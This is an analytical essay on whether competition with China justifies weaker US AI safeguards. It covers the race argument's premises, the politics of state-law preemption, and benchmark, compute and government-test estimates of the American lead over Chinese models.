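# Does competition with China justify weaker AI safeguards?

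## The race argument and the rules it has been used against

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and since about 2017 many American officials and companies have described the two countries as rivals in a race. They often oppose safety rules on the grounds that if American developers have to test, report or wait while Chinese developers do not, China will catch up or pull ahead, and Americans will end up less safe than they were without the rules. The race argument is the claim that competition with China requires the United States to accept fewer or weaker AI safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system, whether required by law or adopted voluntarily by a developer.

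People have used the race argument against very different rules, from limits on facial recognition to a pause in building the most powerful AI systems. It could be sound against some of these rules but not others, so it is more useful to ask whether it justifies giving up a particular safeguard.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips, often for months, and they call the processing power this takes "compute." American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips, which gives the US government leverage. Since October 2022, it has used export controls to restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

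Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called its parameters or weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use those models only through controlled services. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba favor open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, including by changing their safety training. The Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes versions of open models from which third parties have removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

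Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the units of data that models process) from American frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of their own successors. Much of the race argument depends on it, because it could let a lead of a few months grow instead of shrink.

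### Five premises

Politicians usually give the argument in a sentence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's version, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, was "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Spelled out at its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings large and lasting power.
2. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
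3. The American lead is small. (A lead here is the time, in months, by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones on a stated measure.)
4. Safeguards slow the leader.
5. China would not slow in return.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If leadership brought only modest or brief advantages, or if a Chinese lead were only slightly worse than an American one, keeping the lead would not be worth much extra danger. If the American lead were long, the United States would have time for safety work. A safeguard that caused no delay would not shrink the lead. And if China adopted the same safeguard, both countries would slow down and the gap would stay roughly the same.

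The next section covers the size of the lead. The two after it cover the burden safeguards place on a leading developer and whether speed or security does more to preserve the lead. A later section discusses when a lead is worth a greater risk of disaster, given the power it brings and how much it matters who leads. Whether China would slow down in return depends on what both countries want to prevent and on how Beijing has behaved so far, which are covered in separate sections.

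The premise about power comes in two versions, and people switch between them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the argument, traces how Biden administration officials came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever got there first dominate for good. Several of Trump's advisers reject this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology and not on China's. Losing that contest would hurt, but companies can win back lost markets, and it is hard to see why a few months of testing would decide the outcome. The strongest form of the race argument therefore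 depends on the Biden-era version, in which reaching AGI first is decisive.

Even that version has doubters. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a commentary on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities count, how far ahead a country must be, and how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics still matter. Officials have seldom answered these fair questions in public. Bessent told a Breitbart News event on September 8 that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter", which states the premise without supporting it.

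There is also some tension between the idea that a lead is small and the idea that it would bring lasting power. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that AI capabilities spread within months, so the time a country gains by dropping a safeguard soon disappears while the loss of the safeguard remains. A defender of the race argument can reply that if recursive self-improvement lets the first country to automate AI research improve faster from then on, a three-month lead at the right moment could be worth more than a two-year lead at any other. This is a serious reply, but officials who also say that AGI is nowhere near can't consistently make it.

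Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that a safeguard sets the US back in the race, and someone still has to compare that setback with the harm the safeguard prevents. Abiri finds an unstated assumption in the argument, that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Few people would defend that assumption if it were stated openly. Amodei accepts most of the premises. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks that a Chinese lead would create a significant national security risk and that the size of the American lead limits how far companies can slow down, but he still wants them to slow down within that limit. So a person can accept that the race matters and still reject weaker safeguards, and the disagreement is then about how large the setback is compared with the harm prevented.

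### Six kinds of safeguard

Speakers on both sides talk about "guardrails" and "regulation" as though each word named a single thing. At least six kinds of measure go under those names:

- Disclosure and incident reporting. A developer publishes its safety procedures and tells the authorities when something goes wrong. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, has proposed a bill that would require both and would protect employees who report problems, as described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.
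- Testing before release. The developer, or an outside evaluator, checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public gets it.
- Protections against misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, watching accounts for signs of an attack, and guarding the weights against theft.
- Limits on release. The developer withholds a model or some of its abilities, or gives them only to vetted users.
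- Pauses in training. Work on a more capable model stops until some condition is met.
- Rules on everyday uses, including laws on deepfakes, fraud, children's safety online and automated decisions about jobs or loans.

These rules differ greatly in how much they could slow a country in a race. A pause delays development by definition. A reporting duty takes up the time of some lawyers and engineers, who may or may not be the people needed to build the next model. Rules on everyday uses mostly bind the businesses that deploy AI, and nobody has given a clear account of how a deepfake law would delay a training run at OpenAI. Bessent was responding to a proposed pause when he said that China won't pause. His remark is a very weak argument against a requirement to report accidents, but listeners can easily apply it there too because both measures count as regulation.

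One bill can also contain several kinds of rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, includes incident reporting and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Someone can object to the emergency power without objecting to the audits.

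### How the argument entered American politics

The fear of an AI race took hold in Washington in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg used this fear to argue against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", as Transformer recounts. Such restrictions concerned an everyday use of AI and the privacy of the people whose faces it scans, not catastrophic risk.

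ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and when the Senate took up AI the following year, the stated subject was how to regulate it. A Judiciary subcommittee titled its July 2023 hearing "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". In his testimony, Amodei sorted the dangers of AI into near-term, medium-term and long-term, a scheme Abiri later used to argue against deregulation. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

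Biden's officials believed at least as firmly as their successors that the US was in an AI race with China. Transformer cites an Axios report from January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China". But they chose a different policy, trying to slow China by cutting off its chip supply while asking American developers for modest disclosures. An administration can therefore be alarmed about China and still support safeguards.

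The first big campaign to use the race argument against a rule for frontier models was in California. In 2024 the state legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to write to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

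Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek happened to release R1 the same day, and the model's quality startled American investors. David Sacks connected the two events, saying that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". His statement includes three of the five premises (a small lead, safeguards that slow the leader, and a China that won't reciprocate), and it is probably the clearest official version of the argument. But it is factually weak, because the duties he said hamstrung companies were mainly duties to report.

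In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance made the race argument at a summit in Paris. He said that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned in the same speech about authoritarian regimes that use AI to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. Abiri quotes both passages. Vance was arguing largely against the rules of other governments, which the administration was pressing to regulate less.

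A month later companies sent the White House their suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's count, invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. "Winning the Race", the plan released in July 2025, opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who does not side with David Sacks on this question, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan appeared. One Chinese participant told the group that the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. If he was right, American use of the race argument helps to make true one of its own premises, that China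 won't adopt guardrails.

### The attempt to override state laws

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so the states have written most of the rules. Since 2025, the main fight has been over whether the federal government should override, or "preempt," those rules.

The boldest attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed on May 22, 2025, as part of a large budget bill. That month Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and supporters of the moratorium warned that the country would lose to China without it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, a vote that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts among the industry's setbacks. The race argument is a very poor justification for such a moratorium. The argument applies only to rules on frontier models,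 but the moratorium would also have blocked rules on deepfakes, and it would have lasted a decade when the leads under discussion last months.

The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from certain federal broadband funds. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a draft policy statement under which federal rules would displace a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information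 Center, a civil liberties group, argued at each step that neither a president nor an agency has the power to preempt state law. No court had settled the question by May 2026, when Colorado, facing suits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its act with a weaker one based on notices, which removed much of the dispute.

Congress has moved toward a narrower bargain. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override some state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covers only the few companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would impose federal duties on them and, in exchange, stop states from adding new obligations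 on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that deploy AI. Fiefia, who told a panel in Washington on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI," still thinks the states would give up too much.

The terms changed again when Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 midterms. They take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. As of early December 2026, there is no comprehensive federal AI law, and no federal statute overrides state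 AI laws. The executive order and the trade commission's proposal rest on disputed authority. The leading House bill, which would have limited how strict state rules could be, is becoming a minimum standard that states could exceed.

The industry's case now rests only partly on competition with China. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued on the same panel as Fiefia that conflicting state requirements confuse companies and fall hardest on small ones. That argument supports a single rulebook, which could be strict. His association's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Faster adoption by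 American businesses may be good, but it is not the same as a larger lead for American frontier models over Chinese ones.

### September to November 2026

The argument returned to prominence in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needs "some guardrails, some safety measures" but did not want to lose the edge over China, which he called a national security threat. On September 14, CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) that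 Trump thought all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". On September 15, Bessent told a House committee that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

It is hard to tell which rule these men were opposing. Amodei's proposal was under discussion, as was federal legislation in general terms. But Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation without naming any, and Johnson offered no concrete steps. Nobody can estimate how many months of delay a guardrail would cause until it is specified.

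Trump sounded different in a CBS interview broadcast on November 8, five days after losing the midterms. Asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position". *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, in The Indian Express, adds that he was open to working with Democrats on them. He had an electoral reason to be open to this, since 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. He also said that "China has no guardrails", as reported in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The evidence on Chinese rules does not support so strong a claim, as a later section explains.

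Then on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen, he told leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The two statements are compatible. A president can accept domestic rules and refuse international ones, and Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping in September to hold talks on AI. But holding both positions is awkward for anyone who uses the race argument. If the objection to American safeguards is that China would not match them, an international rule binding both countries would be the obvious remedy, and opposing that too leaves the objection in place permanently.

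### Who gains from the argument, and who gains from the rules

Many who cite China as a reason not to regulate AI would profit from the lack of regulation. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race in 2025 and whose chief executive says that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Some officials also have financial ties to the industry, including David Sacks, who is an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. As early as 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials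 later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

These details come from Transformer, which has interests too. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on catastrophic risks, helped pay for the research groups behind Biden's export controls and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses this, and its article is fairly even-handed. It describes how Palantir and Scale AI cited China while winning large defense contracts. It also covers the dispute over chip controls, in which Anthropic cites China in their favor, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology. Samm Sacks called the general method an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

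The opposite charge is that leading laboratories like safety rules because the rules would burden cheaper rivals. Bessent made this charge before the House committee, saying that the large labs must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules that are supposed to bind them. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that his proposed remedy was more open American models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls for a slowdown came at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, fears that the big companies will form a "safety cartel". Loke and von Thun also think the companies' safety worries are genuine. In the interview *Chips,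 spies and a lame duck*, Kaiser Kuo, an American podcaster based in Beijing, observes that people's attitudes toward China tend to line up with whether they favor closed models, as Amodei does, or open ones, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang does.

The charge that the labs support safeguards to limit competition is more plausible for some safeguards than for others. A restriction on open-weight releases would directly affect the labs' cheaper competitors. The duties in the FRONTIER Act would apply to the largest developers but not to most small ones, so they are harder to explain as an attempt to build a cartel.

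The financial motives of people who make the race argument do not settle whether it is sound. Its premises are factual claims, and people with no financial stake can check most of them, including the size of the American lead. If motive were enough to discredit a position, it would discredit the labs' case for safeguards as well as the investors' case against them. Motive should count when a claim rests only on the claimant's word, as when a trade group estimates the cost of complying with a law or a lab describes the danger of a rival's product. It is reasonable to give such claims less weight until someone independent has checked them.

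Selective use of the race argument is also evidence of how strongly the speaker believes it. In December 2025 the same administration that cited China in arguing against safeguards agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and Frame's roundup. David Sacks defends such sales by saying he would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. He may be right, but an official who thought a few months' lead would decide the future of the world would probably be at least as determined to keep the chips from China as to spare developers regulatory paperwork.

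## Measuring the American lead

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes on AI risk, quotes two very different estimates of the American lead. David Sacks has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", while Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell China more chips, has warned that China is "just nanoseconds behind". The evidence is much closer to Sacks's estimate. On broad tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 have been roughly six to eight months behind the best American ones. But the measured lead can range from near zero to almost two years, depending on what is compared and how.

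### The Epoch index

Researchers usually measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored in a set way. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

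To find the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and works out how long ago the leading American model was last at that level or below. It treats scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

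Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 illustrates how the lag is measured. It was released on April 20, 2026, and scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's later table. The first American model to exceed that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on November 18, 2025, so the lag was five months when Kimi was released. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, almost eight points higher than Kimi.

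To convert a gap in points into months, we need a rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Other estimates are closer to 15. A 7-point gap is six months at 14 points a year and about 5.6 months at 15. By this method, Kimi K2.6 trails GPT-5.5 Pro by a little over six months, compared with five months if we count back through release dates.

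Two estimates of China's lag can differ by a month or two without either being wrong, simply because they measure it differently. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that models arrive in jumps, so an American model seldom has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. The lag looks shorter if you count from the American model just above the Chinese one than if you count from the one just below. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores and compare those.

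The rate of improvement matters more. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a 7-point gap would equal 14 months. If progress speeds up, a constant six-month lead will represent a larger difference in ability. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement should therefore track the gap in points as well as in months.

### Gaps in percent

In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, had found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. In October The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had found a gap of 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

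A percentage like this is a poor measure of the lead in time. GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 are less than 5 percent apart on Epoch's scale, but that gap amounts to about half a year. The size of the percentage also depends on the test. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, a gap of 28 percent. Some of the difference from October comes from newer models, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, but it is implausible that the American lead grew ninefold in under two months.

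A rank on one leaderboard is even weaker evidence. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and within a day the model replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A week later, American and British government testers published cyber test results that placed the same model far behind.

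### Open models and Chinese models

Several published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the gap at 4.4 months in a report, according to Mint.

The gap between American and Chinese models is similar to the gap between closed and open models because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But OpenAI and Google have released open models too, and Alibaba keeps some of its best ones closed. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing weights, the best open model would fall further behind, but Chinese developers would be as close to the frontier as before. The gap between the countries is therefore the relevant one for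 the race argument. The open-closed gap matters most to people worried about misuse, because it gives them an idea of how long they have before anyone can download an ability that is now behind a company's controls.

Epoch's four-month estimate also favors open models. It counts an open model as having caught up if, given the uncertainty in the scores, the model has at least a 5 percent chance of being better than the older closed one. If the open model must score higher, the lag becomes six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, which at a rate of 14 points a year is nearly seven months. Epoch gives two reasons the lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models.

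When an American lab holds back a model for safety reasons, the lead measured from released models shrinks, but the lab still has the model. A smaller measured lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards have set American labs back in the race.

### Government tests

One advantage of government evaluations is that developers can't easily tune a model to a test they haven't seen. In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

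CAISI borrows its method from the theory of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of succeeding at a task with difficulty δ. That chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 1 as ability increases. CAISI then looks for when American models had the ability it estimates for the Chinese model.

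DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of translating software between programming languages, and 46 to 79 on a largely private test of abstract reasoning. CAISI is not a neutral party, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results. Its choice to weight the five fields equally is still a judgment, and someone who cared mainly about mathematics would find almost no lag.

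*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. The best open model tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models four months older on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks against a company network, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and it did not try hard to get the best out of the open models. The results also do not show how soon an open model will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has recorded.

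Kimi K3 has not matched the best American models so far. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control in about 20, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which is a month older, on both tests.

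| Comparison | Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | CAISI | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 80,000 Hours | late 2026 | about 6.5 months |
| GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch, as reported by Tom's Hardware | autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
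| Open and closed models, many benchmarks | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Open and closed models | Mozilla, as reported by Mint | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking only | UK AISI | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Total AI compute, US and China | 80,000 Hours | late 2026 | about 16 to 1 |

The four comparisons between the countries agree fairly well, given how much their methods differ. But they rely on overlapping sets of public benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. For the race argument, it seems reasonable to assume a lead of six to eight months and to distrust any estimate that claims to be exact to the month.

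The lead may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reported on November 27 that it could reach nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American labs have improved their defenses against distillation. Nine months is a projection, and no one has measured a lead that long in the newest models.

### What 16 times the compute is worth

Measured by compute, the American lead is much longer. 80,000 Hours puts total American AI compute at about 16 times China's. If the compute developers use to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold lead equals ln 16 / ln 5, or about 1.7, years of growth.

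The length of the lead implied by a compute advantage depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. If training compute triples each year, a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of 2.5 years. If it grows tenfold each year, the lead is 1.2 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses an older estimate of a tenfold American advantage and equates it to a lead of one to two years. 80,000 Hours cites researchers who think China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. All these figures are well above the lag measured in tests, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models, as a later section explains.

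The compute ratio is an unreliable measure of the lead in ability. Much of a country's compute goes to running models for customers, and competing companies split the rest. Ability also depends on more than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 with about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier, yet Kimi scores 22 points higher. Methods improve over time and spread between countries faster than chips do.

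Compute is a better indicator of what a country could do next. The United States could use its 16-fold advantage if it needed to regain lost time, so its position is probably more secure than a lead of six or eight months suggests. It would be less secure if China's supply of chips grew quickly. 80,000 Hours estimates that American factories and their foreign suppliers currently produce about 50 times as much AI computing power as China's do, although China gets most of its compute from American chips.

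### Six reasons people think China is winning

The tests agree that China is behind, but many people in Washington believe it is about to win. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, thinks this is because they confuse the state of the frontier with six other things. Three are inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are results of it (commercial success, adoption of open-weight models and spread through the economy). She also thinks that most of these matter little to frontier progress, and that people often misjudge them because they read Chinese policy documents as descriptions of what China has already done.

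Some people see a Chinese gain in talent in the return of well-known researchers, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. This reply is a good answer to the fear of a mass return, but it is weaker on researchers who never left China. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work.

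China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian gives three replies to the argument that this favors China, and the third is much the strongest. She says that China has less electricity per person, but a data center's power needs don't depend on population. She says that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, which matters only if industry leaves too little for data centers. Finally, she says that China is short of the advanced chips and memory it would need to use the electricity for computing. This reply holds only as long as the shortage lasts, but she claims no more than that, because she is asking whether China could overtake the United States during a limited slowdown.

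American and Chinese labs start with much the same, mostly Western, internet data, despite the belief that a surveillance state with a billion internet users must have more. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and China's big platforms keep their data from outsiders and from one another. The later stages of training, where models practice on specialized problems, also account for a growing share of the work. Qian cites an estimate that these stages would rise from 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026. China's industry for producing data for these stages is young, and its labs still buy some of what they need. A critic could answer that China has more factories, which also generate data, and that this might matter a good deal for robots.

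Commercial success is the easiest of the six measures to check, and the United States is ahead on it. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A Bloomberg analyst quoted in The Business Times thinks the Chinese industry could stay unprofitable until 2030 because its companies are in a price war.

China does lead in open-weight adoption. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are based on Chinese models, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek's V3, with some government money. Qian's general reply still applies, because a download brings DeepSeek no chips and little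 revenue, and so does little to move Chinese labs toward the frontier. It may bring China valuable influence abroad, but that is not a lead in ability.

### The frontier and the factory

The remaining issue is the spread of AI through the economy, where critics have the best grounds for disagreeing with Qian. Her analysis is about who has the most capable model, and they deny that this decides the contest.

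Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, argues that China is wearing down the profits of expensive American models with cheap ones that are good enough for mass use, rather than really competing for the frontier. Prices support his argument. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A scholar writing for Harvard Kennedy School argues that leadership in language models does not bring leadership in the physical world, which requires manufacturers willing to put robots on the factory floor, local governments that push them to do so, and investors willing to fund it. China already leads in robots, according to the Stanford survey. Astral Codex Ten describes the Chinese plan as accepting models that are a year or two behind and using them sooner in factories, drones and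 missile targeting.

This objection is serious because a country that uses slightly worse models in a hundred thousand factories could well become richer and better armed than one with slightly better models that few factories use.

Hacking is a partial exception, because an attacker doesn't need a factory to use a better model, and the frontier models are well ahead at hacking. Recursive self-improvement would be a larger exception, since it could make even a short lead in models matter more than any number of robots.

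Even if the deployment view is right, it gives little support to the race argument. If factories and drones decide the contest, the rules that deserve scrutiny are those that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI, rather than those on frontier models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be failing as cheaper open models gain ground. That is a reason to help American companies make and adopt cheap models, but not much of a reason to drop safeguards on the most expensive ones.

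### How the number goes wrong in debate

The most common error is to change the measure partway through an argument. Someone says that China is about to overtake the United States, hears that its models are more than half a year behind, and responds by citing robots or downloads. Those may be good points, but they concern a different kind of lead and usually a different kind of safeguard. Journalists make a milder version of this error. Tom's Hardware describes the gap as growing from "three to six months" to nine, but the first figure is Mozilla's for how far open models trail closed ones, and the second is for how far Chinese models trail Western ones, so some of that growth may come from the change of measure.

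Claims about the lead also depend on which models the speaker has in mind. Sacks said GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. UK AISI found the same model four to seven months behind at hacking. Sacks may be partly right, since he referred only to "currently available" models and American labs hold some back, but a listener would think the lead had gone.

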